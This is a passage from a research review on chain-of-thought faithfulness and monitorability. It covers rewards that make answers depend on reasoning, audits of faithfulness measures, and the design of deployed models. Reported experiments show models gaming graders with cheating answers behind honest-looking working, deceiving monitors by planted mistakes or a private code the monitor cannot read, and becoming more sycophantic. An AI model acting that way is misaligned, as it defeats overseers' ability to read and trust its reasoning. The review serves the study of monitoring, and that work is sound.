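| Both in one reward | 49.8 | 63.7 | 0.428 | 0.697 |
| ReMUL | 53.0 | 68.4 | 0.462 | 0.728 |
| Reward for acknowledging hints | 46.4 | 78.4 | 0.389 | 0.672 |

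The matching reward alone lowered accuracy by about three points. Combining it with a correctness reward did not restore the lost accuracy and also eliminated the gains in faithfulness. During training, the matching part of the combined reward rose slowly while the correctness part stagnated.

ReMUL trains for the two goals separately. Reinforcement learning uses only the matching reward, and supervised fine-tuning then teaches correct answers, with a loss on the answer tokens alone. This recovered the lost accuracy and kept more than half of the gain in acknowledged hints. But training on answer tokens with the question in view can teach the model to answer without relying on its reasoning, and both AOC measures lost part of their gains.

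The improvements are modest, and some test sets are small. Two benchmarks have 120 and 202 questions, and the hint test counts only questions where the hint changed the answer. The AOC figures also need careful interpretation because the team computed them from accuracy, so a model that answers worse throughout gets a higher AOC. Lower accuracy may explain some of the rise in AOC under the matching reward alone, but not the rise under ReMUL, which produced a more accurate model than the original.

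The results depended on having several different listeners. When three copies of the speaker served as listeners, the speaker kept its accuracy but lost most of the gain in acknowledged hints. With one randomly chosen listener, its accuracy fell below that of the untrained model on both benchmarks tested.

### Shuffling the steps

Truncation and planted mistakes both change what the reasoning contains. If the answer changes as a result, the model may have been following the argument, or it may only have lost a useful fact. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, try to separate the two by keeping every step and changing the order. (The lead author is Xiao Yu, not the Qinan Yu who proposed CIR and SR.)

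Suppose the reasoning has four lines:

1. Start with 5.
2. Double it to get 10.
3. Subtract 3 to get 7.
4. Square it to get 49.

A shuffled version might put the lines in the order 4, 1, 3, 2. It contains the same statements but no longer forms a calculation, and it ends on 10. Shuffling should lower the probability a model gives 49 if the model reads the lines as a sequence, but not if it had already reached 49 from the question.

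CRoS treats each line as a step and draws two random orders that differ enough from the original. A frozen copy of the model from before training then computes the probability of the answer under each order. With C for the original reasoning and C̃₁ and C̃₂ for the shuffled versions, the score is

F = ln p₀(A | Q, C) − ½ [ln p₀(A | Q, C̃₁) + ln p₀(A | Q, C̃₂)]

(For answers of several tokens, it uses the average log-probability per token.)

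Log-probabilities vary widely from question to question, so the reward uses only the ranking of F among the correct responses to the same question. The lowest-ranked response loses 0.3, the highest-ranked gains 0.3, and the adjustments for the rest are evenly spaced in between. In the example below, which uses invented probabilities, three of eight responses are correct.

| Correct response | Original order | Shuffled orders | F | Ranking term | Total reward |
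|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 90%, 92% | 0.04 | −0.3 | 0.9 |
| Second | 80% | 60%, 50% | 0.38 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Third | 90% | 45%, 30% | 0.90 | +0.3 | 1.5 |

The totals include 1 for a correct answer and 0.2 for the right format. A wrong answer in the right format gets only 0.2, so the model can never gain by replacing a correct answer with a wrong one that depends more on the reasoning. The ranking also gives the model something to learn from when all eight responses are correct and an outcome reward would score them equally.

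Ranking was essential to improving on the outcome reward alone, which gave an average accuracy of 38.0% over five difficulty levels. With a weight of 1, accuracy was 34.5% using the raw score and 39.8% using ranking. Ranking with the weight of 0.3 gave 41.3%.

### Accuracy on unseen tasks

The team trained Gemma 3 4B on two kinds of puzzle, one about family and work relationships and the other about filling in number grids. They then tested it on five kinds of logic puzzle and game it had not trained on. Every trained version also received the outcome reward.

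| Reward added to the outcome reward | Accuracy, 100 questions per task (%) | Accuracy, 500 questions per task (%) | Mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 37.0 | 35.9 | 1,331 |
| None | 41.8 | 43.6 | 1,890 |
| Early answering | 34.2 | 34.3 | 350 |
| CIR | 34.2 | 35.4 | 316 |
| Adding mistakes | 43.0 | 41.9 | 754 |
| SR | 43.8 | 40.6 | – |
| CRoS | 46.8 | 44.9 | 1,762 |

On the smaller test, CRoS beat the outcome reward by five points. With 500 questions per task, its lead shrank to 1.3 points, which is about what chance could produce. In three other set-ups, CRoS led by 5.8 points after training on number grids alone, by 2.0 with the larger Gemma 3 12B, and by 0.2 after training on five kinds of game. These results suggest that CRoS does not reduce accuracy and may raise it slightly.

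The early-answering and CIR rewards, however, left the model no more accurate than before training, or slightly less accurate. Qinan Yu and colleagues reported no loss from CIR, but they measured accuracy on tasks that the model had trained on. Most of the loss was on unfamiliar tasks. On its two training tasks, Gemma trained with the CIR reward scored 32.5%, only two points below Gemma trained with the outcome reward.

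The performance loss from CIR also depended on the set-up. When trained only on number grids, the model reached 43.4% on the unseen tasks with CIR, compared with 39.2% with the outcome reward. The main comparison used CIR's raw score with a weight of 1. Switching to the ranking and weight that CRoS uses raised CIR's result from 34.2% to 39.4%, which closes about two-thirds of the gap to the outcome reward.

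### What the rewards did to the text

The early-answering reward is given whenever a truncated chain leads to a different answer from the full one. Useful reasoning can earn this reward, but so can reasoning so empty that the model has to guess wherever the chain is cut. The lengths in the table suggest that training produced empty reasoning, since the text shrank to less than a fifth of its usual length under the early-answering and CIR rewards. A judge model rated only 41% and 31% of the steps informative, respectively, compared with 52% for the outcome reward and 54% for CRoS. The reasoning explicitly derived the final answer in 27% and 30% of cases, compared with 74% for CRoS.

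Adding SR to CIR brought the average length back up to 1,376 tokens. Accuracy rose only to 38.2%, so short length did not fully explain the low accuracy.

The reward for planted mistakes had a different side effect. It discouraged self-correction, because a model that corrects a planted mistake keeps its original answer and gets no reward for that test. The share of responses with phrases such as "wait" or "actually" fell from 18% under the outcome reward to 12%. On Countdown, a game about reaching a target number, the share of steps that tried out a calculation fell from 80% to 31%, while CRoS kept it at 74%. In both cases, the text contains less of the working that readers would want to check, even though the answer is more sensitive to changes in the text.

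ReMUL also reduced backtracking by about a tenth on average. Sivakumaran and colleagues consider this an improvement because the reasoning becomes more direct and a judge model rated it slightly easier to read. Whether fewer corrections are good depends on whether the model was exploring or just repeating itself, and counting the word "wait" doesn't distinguish the two.

Xiao Yu and colleagues also report that CRoS improves the quality of the reasoning, but in their results with one response per question, it produced more correct answers without making a correct answer more likely to have sound reasoning behind it. They used a judge model to check the reasoning behind correct answers. With CRoS, 45.8% of responses had a correct answer, and 19.4% had both a correct answer and sound reasoning. These figures were 44.2% and 18.8% for the outcome reward, and 36.0% and 15.3% for the untrained model.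 In all three cases, about 42% of the correct answers had sound reasoning.

### What the shuffling score measures

Shuffling also does not fully preserve information. In the four-line example, the order carries information, because "double it" can only be understood from the line before it. The final line also often states the answer, so moving it to the middle could lower the answer's probability in a model that just copies the last number it reads.

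The team tested for a similar effect by inserting, at different points in the reasoning, a sentence that reveals the answer. Scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.12 for CRoS, from 0.25 to 0.68 for early answering and from 0.36 to 0.54 for adding mistakes. The team concludes that CRoS is more stable, but the scores are on different scales. In relative terms, CRoS varied more than adding mistakes, since its highest score was 1.7 times its lowest, compared with 1.5 times for adding mistakes.

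Using a frozen copy keeps the model from learning to interpret its own text in a way the original model wouldn't, but F then measures how the original model, rather than the trained one, would respond to the shuffled steps. The trained model could therefore write orderly reasoning, earn the reward and still base its answer on the question rather than the reasoning.

### More open about hints, and more easily led

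The hint test does use the trained model's own behaviour. The team ran it with wrong hints on questions the model had answered correctly without a hint.

| Reward added to the outcome reward | Hint acknowledged (%) | Sycophancy rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.2 | 10.6 |
| None | 18.8 | 13.9 |
| Early answering | 4.8 | 15.4 |
| CIR | 10.7 | 19.1 |
| Adding mistakes | 16.1 | 15.9 |
| SR | 13.3 | 10.6 |
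| CRoS | 34.0 | 21.8 |

CRoS reached an acknowledgement rate of 34.0%, compared with 20.2% for the next best, the untrained model. The other four dependence rewards all made acknowledgements rarer than the outcome reward did. Under a stricter rule that requires the reasoning to name the hint's source or the suggested answer, CRoS still led, with 26.0% compared with 13.3% for the next best.

The sycophancy column complicates this result, because the model trained with CRoS gave in to hints about twice as often as the untrained one. If the sycophancy rate is the share of questions on which a hint changed the model's answer, multiplying it by the share of those cases in which the model didn't acknowledge the hint gives a rough estimate of how often hints changed answers without acknowledgement. That comes to 14% for CRoS, 11% for the outcome reward and 8% for the untrained model. By this estimate,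 the model trained with CRoS is more likely to acknowledge a hint that changed its answer, but it also gives more answers that were changed by unacknowledged hints.

CRoS also made the model less likely to decline unanswerable questions. On one set, the refusal rate fell from 11.3% to 4.0%. The team suggests that a model that relies more on its reasoning is more easily influenced by whatever that reasoning contains, and that rewarding dependence may inherently have this effect. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) likewise report that models whose answers depend more on individual steps are more susceptible to sycophancy. Both results are correlations across a handful of models, so the explanation remains tentative.

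### Rewarding shared information

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, reward dependence without altering the reasoning. They target I(A; C | Q), which measures how much the reasoning (C) reveals about the answer (A) beyond what the question (Q) does. This quantity must be above zero for a monitor that reads the reasoning to outperform one that reads only the question. A positive value is not enough, because the information may not concern what the monitor is looking for.

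GRPO makes the quantity easy to estimate because it already samples several chains per question, 16 in this case. The score for one response is

ln p(A | Q, C) − ln [average of p(A | Q, C′) over all 16 chains C′]

Suppose four of the 16 chains lead to the answer 12. Each of those four makes 12 almost certain, and the other chains make it almost impossible. The average probability of 12 across all 16 chains is then about 0.25, and the four responses each score about ln 4, or 1.39. If all 16 chains lead to 12, the average is close to 1 and every score is close to zero. The reward therefore has little effect on questions where the model always gives the same answer, regardless of how it reaches that answer.

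The team designed tasks that could be cheated. In a maths task, the grader accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. In a coding task, the model could write a program that passed only the two tests it could see. In a third task, the model had to translate theorems into Lean, and any statement that compiled earned the reward, even if it was meaningless. Some training runs also rewarded the model when a monitor reading its reasoning judged that it was not cheating.

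In the maths and Lean tasks, the model learned to write working that looked genuine and then submit a cheating answer, even without pressure from the monitor. Rewarding it for passing the monitor made this worse. The information score discourages this behaviour because honest-looking working unrelated to the submitted answer predicts that answer no better than any other chain would.

With the score added, the model stopped cheating on the coding task and never started on the maths task. On the Lean task it cheated less but did not stop. The reasoning also became more complete, as rated by a judge model on a scale from 0 to 4. The rating rose from 0.97 to 2.47 on the Lean task and from 1.67 to 2.60 on the coding task, but only from 3.27 to 3.33 on the maths task. The curves for cheating and monitor accuracy are averages of three training runs, which is better support than most of these methods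 have.

The score doesn't prevent the model from writing its answer into the reasoning. To see whether a more capable model would do this, the team trained GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and sometimes told it how the grader worked.

| Reward | What the prompt disclosed | Accuracy (%) | Reasoning that stated the answer at least twice (%) | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
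| Information score | Nothing | 81.6 | 3.8 | 0.051 |
| Information score | Predictable answers earn more | 91.3 | 55.1 | 0.064 |
| Information score | The formula and how to exploit it | 90.0 | 26.0 | 0.058 |
| Task reward | Nothing | 91.4 | 0.6 | 0.039 |
| Task reward | The formula and how to exploit it | 89.8 | 2.0 | 0.041 |

The team emphasises that a judge found explicit attempts to game the grader in only about 1% of responses. But repetition of the answer was far more common, and the information score rose by a quarter in the run with the most repetition. The repetition may not have caused that rise, but it makes the 1% figure less reassuring.

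These figures don't clearly show how much the information score reduces accuracy. With the standard prompt, it reduced accuracy by almost ten points compared with the task reward, but the two gave equal accuracy when the prompt disclosed the formula. A real reduction should not depend so heavily on a description of the grader, so differences between training runs may partly explain the result.

A further experiment showed a more basic weakness in the information score, which can reward reasoning that only the model can read. The team rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for solving simple equations while convincing a monitor that it would fail. With the information score added, one of five runs produced an extreme private code that the monitor could not follow, and the model could no longer solve the equations. This run still earned by far the highest information score, because the score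 uses the model's own probabilities and so counts a code the model can read as informative. In three other runs, the model planted mistakes in its reasoning and then ignored them, and in the remaining run it gave up on deceiving the monitor. Computing the score with a different model's probabilities would penalise private codes, but the team expects that to make estimation and training harder.

### Consistency, predictability and disclosure

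Some methods reward properties close to dependence. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. They call a response faithful if its final answer matches the conclusion of its reasoning, but a match does not show that the reasoning caused the answer. Reinforcement learning for accuracy made matches less frequent, and a reward for matching restored them.

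When this reward was combined with training examples that included misleading captions, which were meant to make the model more robust, training risked collapsing onto shortcut strategies and robustness improved little. Neither the reward nor the captions had this effect alone. Training with the captions alone improved robustness, but consistency drifted, so the difficulty lies in pursuing robustness and consistency at once.

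Reasoning may also have contributed little to these models' accuracy before. Zhao and colleagues cut the reasoning short in five models that other developers had trained with reinforcement learning, and accuracy mostly changed by less than three points. One model, ViGoRL-Spatial, did better without its reasoning on all five benchmarks. In such a model, a consistency reward can make the text and the answer agree without making the answer depend on the text.

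Counterfactual simulation training, which Hase and Potts proposed in 2026, rewards reasoning that lets a second model predict how the first would respond to altered inputs, according to Basu and Chakraborty. Reasoning that accurately describes the model's habits could earn the reward even if the model had chosen its answer before reasoning.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) rewards disclosure. A judge model checks in one call whether the answer agrees with an added cue, and in another whether the reasoning openly cites the cue as a reason. The reward combines the two verdicts.

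ReMUL compares the matching reward with a reward for acknowledging hints, and shows that a model can disclose more while its answers depend less on its reasoning. The hint reward raised acknowledgements by more than 12 points, three times as much as the matching reward did. But the model became less sensitive to truncation of its reasoning and to mistakes planted in it, and its accuracy fell by about five points.

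## Audits of whether measured dependence is real

Most of the evidence that a training method works comes from altering the reasoning and counting how many answers change. But answers can change for reasons unrelated to what the reasoning says, and a reward based on such a test will reinforce those changes too. Several teams have therefore examined the tests, and one also trained a model with a reward for dependence and audited the result.

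### Deciding when to speak

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied a model that reads a conversation between several people and decides whether to speak or stay silent. It should speak if, for example, the group has settled on a wrong deadline. The data came from about 16,000 synthetic conversations, in which speaking is right at about 13% of decision points. The main model, Qwen3-8B, can answer directly or reason first with the same parameters.

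| Training | Reasons first | Macro-F1 | Spoke when silence was right (%) | Silent when speaking was right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.096 | 98.9 | 2.6 |
| None | Yes | 0.536 | 23.2 | 57.9 |
| Fine-tuned on decisions | No | 0.620 | 27.6 | 7.9 |
| Fine-tuned on decisions | Yes | 0.367 | 62.4 | 23.7 |
| Correctness reward | Yes | 0.520 | 32.9 | 39.5 |
| Correctness and dependence reward | Yes | 0.549 | 25.4 | 47.4 |

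Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for speaking and for silence, so the rare cases count as much as the common ones. Judging from the error rates, only 38 of the 400 test items called for speaking. The fine-tuned classifier missed 3 of them, and the untrained model missed 22 when it reasoned first. A model that never spoke would score about 0.475, so 0.536 is a modest result.

Mendi and Bent describe the gap between the classifier's score of 0.620 and the reasoning model's 0.536 as a tradeoff between capability and auditability. But the classifier was trained on the task and the reasoning model was not, so the gap doesn't measure how much reasoning reduces performance. Without training, reasoning before answering raised the score from 0.096 to 0.536.

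Training did not close the gap. Fine-tuning on decisions without reasoning produced the best classifier, but when that model reasoned first, it did worse than the model without fine-tuning. The team also fine-tuned the model on its own reasoning, computing the loss only on the decision. To avoid teaching it to justify a known answer, they kept only reasoning that had led to the right decision, so the training data contained no cases the model had got wrong. The model still reasoned in about 99% of cases, but its score fell to 0.455, or to 0.357 when half of the training examples called for speaking.

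The team attributes these drops to too many speaking examples in the training data, which made the model speak too readily. The model's ability to rank cases barely changed. Its AUROC, the chance that a random case for speaking gets a higher score than a random case for silence, was 0.637 before training and 0.66 after training on the half-and-half data. But the score of 0.455 came from training data with the same share of speaking examples as the full set of conversations, so an excess of speaking examples can't explain all of the loss.

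During reinforcement learning, all eight responses earned the same reward in about 15 of every 16 GRPO groups, so the model learned nothing from those groups, even when all eight responses were wrong. More varied sampling, larger groups and longer training reduced the share of uniform groups to about 3 in 16, but performance levelled off at the same point. A general shortage of training signal is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the plateau, although the remaining uniform groups may include the most confident errors.

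### What the dependence reward paid for

The dependence reward adds a bonus to correct decisions:

R = 1 + 0.3 · dep if the decision is correct, otherwise 0

In the version that the team audited, dep is 1 if cutting the reasoning off partway changes the decision, and 0 if it does not. (That version had a macro-F1 of 0.500. The 0.549 in the table belongs to a version that compared the full reasoning with an empty reasoning section.)

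However, cutting the reasoning also changes how the model operates. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B speaks at almost every opportunity, and a damaged chain of thought pushes it back towards doing so. If silence is right and the full reasoning leads to silence, the model speaks after the cut, so the response earns 1.3 instead of 1. Replacing the reasoning with unrelated text might have had the same effect. When speaking is right, a cut will seldom change the decision, because the model tends to speak without reasoning anyway. The bonus therefore goes mostly to correct silences, and the model can earn it by depending on the presence of some reasoning text, whatever that text says.

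To separate the effect of the reasoning's content from the effect of having any text there, Mendi and Bent replaced the reasoning with neutral filler of matched length. In the untrained model, cutting the reasoning in half changed 27.7% of decisions, while filler changed 40.3%. Nearly all the changes were from silence to speaking. The 12.6-point difference measures how much the content of the first half of the reasoning helps preserve the original decision. The difference is too large to be chance on these items, so the content matters, but much less than the raw rates suggest.

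The control has a limit, because it measures only what the first half contributes. The effect of losing the second half remains mixed up with the change of mode. That could be a serious omission here, since the decision seems to form late. The team trained simple classifiers to predict the decision from the model's internal vectors. Their AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 for the first three-quarters of the reasoning, close to the 0.631 of a classifier that saw only the words of the conversation. At the end it jumped to 0.976. (By then the model may have written its decision down, in which case the classifier could simply be reading it back.)

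The result also affects other filler tests. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) replaces reasoning with padding of equal length because deleting the reasoning would put the model into its no-reasoning configuration. In *Why2Speak*, filler also moved the model towards that configuration. Wang and colleagues count every answer that changes under filler as evidence of dependence. The untrained Qwen3-8B would score 40.3% by that rule, but it would be impossible to tell how much of that score came from the content of the reasoning.

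After training with the dependence reward, the difference between filler and truncation was 8.0 points, lower than before training. The reason the model gave for speaking matched the intended one in 47.4% of cases, compared with 37.8% for the untrained model. But when two people sorted a sample of those reasons into the same five categories, or none, they agreed only 38.3% of the time. Even a better match would not show that the reason influenced the decision.

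### Variation between training runs

Mendi and Bent trained the model three times with each reward, changing only the random seed. The table shows the difference between the filler and truncation rates, in percentage points.

| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.6 | −7.0 | 11.0 | 2.9 |
| Correctness and dependence | 8.0 | 11.0 | 6.3 | 8.4 |

A team that had trained only the second pair of models would have reported that the dependence reward added 18 points, while a team that had trained only the third would have reported a loss of almost 5. The usual significance test accounts for variation between conversations but not between training runs, so each of the six results was statistically significant on its own, including the negative one.

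The dependence reward averaged 5.6 points higher than the other reward, but with this much variation between runs, the difference could easily be luck. If the spread in these six runs is typical, detecting such a difference reliably would take more than 20 runs per reward, or roughly 100 hours of training for a model of this size at two to three hours per run. None of the six runs reached the untrained model's 12.6 points, so there is no sign that either reward increased dependence on content.

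### A negative result without a penalty

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) report a broader failure in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*. Their abstract describes an attempt to make models rely on their reasoning by penalising unfaithful reasoning. But the body of the paper describes no penalty or training, only experiments that change the prompt and test internal vectors, so it can't show that such a penalty fails.

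The changed prompt told the model that an auditor was monitoring it and asked it to write down any thoughts about evaluation or manipulation. A program scored the reasoning from 0 to 100 for signs of manipulation, mostly by searching for phrases in 19 categories. The average score rose by 5.1 points, which is unsurprising because the prompt asked for such remarks.

The second test used activation patching, which copies internal vectors from one run of a network into another. The team ran each question with and without reasoning, then replaced the vectors at the reasoning tokens with vectors from the run without reasoning. They recorded the drop in the log-probability of a fixed answer, with negative drops counted as zero, and did the same for randomly chosen tokens outside the reasoning. With D for the drop from patching the reasoning and D₀ for the drop from patching the other tokens, the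 influence of the reasoning is

max(0, D − D₀) / (D + D₀)

For example, drops of 3 and 1 give a score of 0.5. Drops of 1 and 3 give zero, even though patching the reasoning made the answer less likely.

The main test covered eight questions on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters.

| Task | Scores |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.080, 0.000, 0.125 |
| Logic | 0.367, 0.564, 0.000 |
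| Factual questions | 0.000, 0.000 |

The mean score is 0.142 and the highest is 0.564, although the paper's text gives 0.166 and 0.375. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that answers mostly bypass the reasoning. But each score is an average over layers, and all four questions that scored above zero reached the maximum of 1 at some layers.

A more basic problem is that the team wrote the reasoning by hand, and the prompts printed in the paper already end with the answer, as in "Final answer: 120". The model can read 120 there without using the reasoning, so patching the reasoning may have little effect even if the model would normally depend on it. The answer probabilities are also implausible. The model supposedly gave 120 a probability of about one in a billion after working that ended in 120. The test probably did not measure how the model chooses an answer.

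The team also scored one true and one false answer to each of ten TruthfulQA questions. Seventeen of the 20 scores were zero and the highest was 0.009, but this version replaced the vectors with noise. They report high bypass on StrategyQA for Qwen and for DialoGPT-large, an older chat model with about 800 million parameters. These are pilot results on very small models, and they provide little evidence about methods that train a model to use its reasoning.

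### Scores that follow accuracy

Even a well-run test can make a competent model look unfaithful. Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes by the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, and they took a high share as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović applied this measure to three other model families on the same eight benchmarks.

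Llama 2 and Pythia models showed a similar pattern, though the turning point was not always at 13 billion parameters. Llama 2 models gave the same answer more often as they grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters. In the Pythia family, the share of matching answers fell until about 1 billion parameters and then rose.

The high shares for the smallest Pythia models had a mundane cause. These models tended to choose the same letter whatever the question was, so reasoning seldom changed their answer. Bentham and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the options and dividing by how often the model still chose the same letter:

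corrected score = (same answer with and without reasoning) / (same letter after shuffling)

Accuracy explained only 2.5% of the variation in the original score but 74% of the variation in the corrected one. This was taken as a reason to doubt that the measure captures faithfulness.

Part of that correlation comes from the correction itself. On a four-option question, a perfectly accurate model keeps its letter only if the correct option stays in place, which happens a quarter of the time, so the correction multiplies its score by four. A model that always picks (A) always keeps its letter, so its score doesn't change.

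The underlying concern is still sound, because accuracy limits how often answers can change. If a model is right on 90% of questions both with and without reasoning, its two answers must agree on at least 80% of them. So the model could follow its reasoning closely whenever it reasons and still look unfaithful. A training method could also raise the dependence score just by making the model worse at answering directly.

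Accuracy can also distort a score through the choice of which answers to count. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, tested models on arithmetic problems where a program could work out the correct answer after any edit. They recorded whether the model got the original problem right (G) and whether its answer changed correctly after the edit (D), each as 1 or 0. Counting only the problems with G = 1 shifts the score by

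covariance of D and G / share of problems with G = 1

All four models tested followed the edit on a larger share of problems when only the problems they solved were counted. For example, if a model solves 80 of 100 problems and follows the edit on 72 of those and 8 of the other 20, it scores 80% over all the problems and 90% over the ones it solved. For GLM-5.3, the main model in the study, the increase was 7.4 points on 1,000 problems. Problems with more operations accounted for 42.8% of the increase, and the cause of the rest is unknown.

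Akter and colleagues also reported sensitivity scores only for questions that the model had answered correctly, so a change in accuracy during training would change which questions they compared. This need not reverse their result.

### Copying the last line

The sentence that states the answer is a further confound. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models worked solutions to GSM8K problems and introduced errors into the final third of each solution. These errors lowered Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 points. When Garcia removed only the sentence stating the answer, the same kind of errors lowered accuracy by 4 points. Most of the apparent dependence on the last steps therefore came from the sentence stating the answer.

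Garcia also kept the working correct and changed only the stated answer to a wrong one. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave that wrong answer in 63–100% of cases. The rate was 30% for Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, and about 1% for Qwen 2.5-32B. Larger models may therefore be less prone to this error, but most of the training methods above were tested on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

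The steps may still be useful when a model writes its own solution. In separate tests, fewer than 5% of answers were settled early in the writing. A model may need the steps to reach an answer and then copy that answer from the text, in which case a test on finished text detects only the copying.

### Testing the tests

A direct way to evaluate a measure is to apply it to explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created such cases by changing what a model treats as fact. For example, one model is told that Rihanna is a researcher and another that she is a lawyer. Both should answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but the explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful only for the first model. A good measure should give the faithful explanation the higher score, which random guessing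 would do half the time.

The study tested seven measures on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B. The table shows how often four of the measures ranked the explanations correctly, with results for Qwen first and Gemma second.

| Measure | Fact checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
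| Filler tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |

No measure did significantly better than chance on every task and model. The filler test was the best measure on fact checking with Qwen but scored far below chance on the same task with Gemma. Paraphrasing, which counts an explanation as faithful if rewording it leaves the answer unchanged, was the most reliable by a small margin.

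These scores come from graded versions of the tests, which record how far the answer's probability moves. Yes-or-no versions, which record only whether the answer changed, scored much lower. On fact checking with Qwen, the filler test fell from 0.824 to 0.008 because most explanations tied, and a tie counts as a failure. In such cases a yes-or-no test can't distinguish between the explanations, though it isn't necessarily misleading.

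The benchmark has weaknesses of its own. Zaman and Srivastava mostly changed the facts by adding a sentence to the prompt, and they wrote the explanations instead of taking them from the models. On the analogy task, their check suggested that the changes often hadn't worked, so the results for that task deserve less weight.

Later work with other kinds of labels also casts doubt on these measures. *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) uses 13 tasks designed so that the output shows which intermediate steps the model must have taken. On 3,066 labelled chains of thought from ten models, most measures performed close to chance, and they did worse on longer chains. The best measure had an AUROC of 0.70 for whole chains, and another had 0.59 for single steps.

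Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, instead used human judgements to test a score that removes each step in turn and averages the change in the answer's probability. Its AUROC was 0.349, so it usually rated unfaithful reasoning as more faithful than faithful reasoning. A baseline that predicted unfaithful reasoning whenever the answer was wrong reached 0.696, and only a language model acting as judge did better, at 0.782.

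They suggest that a model which has really solved a problem can recover the answer when a step is missing, whereas a justification built around an answer fails without that step. Human labels may partly reflect how plausible the reasoning seemed, but they found the same reversal on reasoning that followed a hint, where the labels came from an experiment.

Measures also disagree about the same text. In their later study of hints, Zaman and Srivastava found that up to 60% of the Llama 3.2 3B reasoning that failed the hint test passed the filler test. Some of the disagreement could come from errors by the judge that looked for mentions of the hint. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. But the findings held when they kept only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words.

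### Controls for a convincing study

A study that claims to have made answers depend on reasoning should include these controls:

1. Filler of the same length, to show how many answers change because the model has left its usual mode. *Why2Speak* would otherwise have overstated the effect of content.
2. Edits that keep the reasoning readable but imply a particular different answer. Truncation removes information as well as the argument, as the developers of CRoS objected, and a changed answer may be only a guess.
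3. A version of the test with the stated answer removed. In Garcia's experiment, one sentence accounted for most of the measured dependence.
4. Accuracy without reasoning, reported for every model. A dependence score can otherwise rise because a model has become worse at answering directly.
5. Scores over all questions, including those the model got wrong, because Pan and Pan found that leaving them out inflated the result.
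6. The same access to the question for both models during the test. A model that can't see the question will fail without its reasoning, whatever it learned in training.
7. A check of the measure on cases where the right result is known, including one where the answer must come from the reasoning. The patching test of Sathyanarayanan and colleagues had no such case, and Jia and colleagues' KL measure ranked two models in the opposite order from the hint test.
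8. A test that differs from the one used as the reward. Truncation supplied the bonus in *Why2Speak*, and only the comparison with filler showed that dependence on content had not grown.
9. Several training runs per method, with the run as the unit of comparison. With one run of each reward, Mendi and Bent could have reported anything from a large gain to a loss.

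## What is known from large deployed models

The language models that researchers have trained with a hidden question, a mask or a modified update had at most 12 billion parameters. The models most people use are far larger and learn from a much wider range of tasks. In both, the answer tokens can attend to the question by default, so the same methods could in principle apply. But how useful these methods are depends on how much a model can work out without writing anything down, and that changed a great deal for large models during 2026.

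### Disclosed designs

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a flagship model released in September, discusses monitoring of the reasoning at some length but mentions no restriction that forces answers to depend on it. The company's March 2026 announcement of a study on reasoning text, described below, doesn't mention one either. DeepSeek-AI's report on R1 describes a model that can still see the question when it answers. These documents come from only two developers, and companies keep much of their architecture secret, so a deployed model could have such a restriction without any public mention.

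The best-known reported change to Astra's design could instead let the model do more reasoning without writing it down. Kahn (2026), a journalist at Fortune, reported that OpenAI used "recurrent depth" in part of the network, which means running the same layers several times before the model produces a token. This lets the model think for longer before each token of its reasoning, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*. For example, a hypothetical 60-layer network that runs 20 of its layers four times does as much sequential work per token as a 120-layer network. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argued that a long enough computation has to pass through written tokens. With recurrent depth, a computation must be longer before their argument applies.

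### Ability without written reasoning

In November 2026, a team at OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*. Monitorability means how well an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm. The team studied how well a model performs without a chain of thought and how well it can control the text of its chain of thought, using both as proxies for monitorability. The study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

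A set of architectural changes improved performance without written reasoning, as did lower perplexity in the base model (the network before fine-tuning). Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. Developers usually report its logarithm, the average log loss per token.

Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's own figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. On the company's main evaluation set, log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has since fallen below 0.8, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the model gives to the actual next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%.

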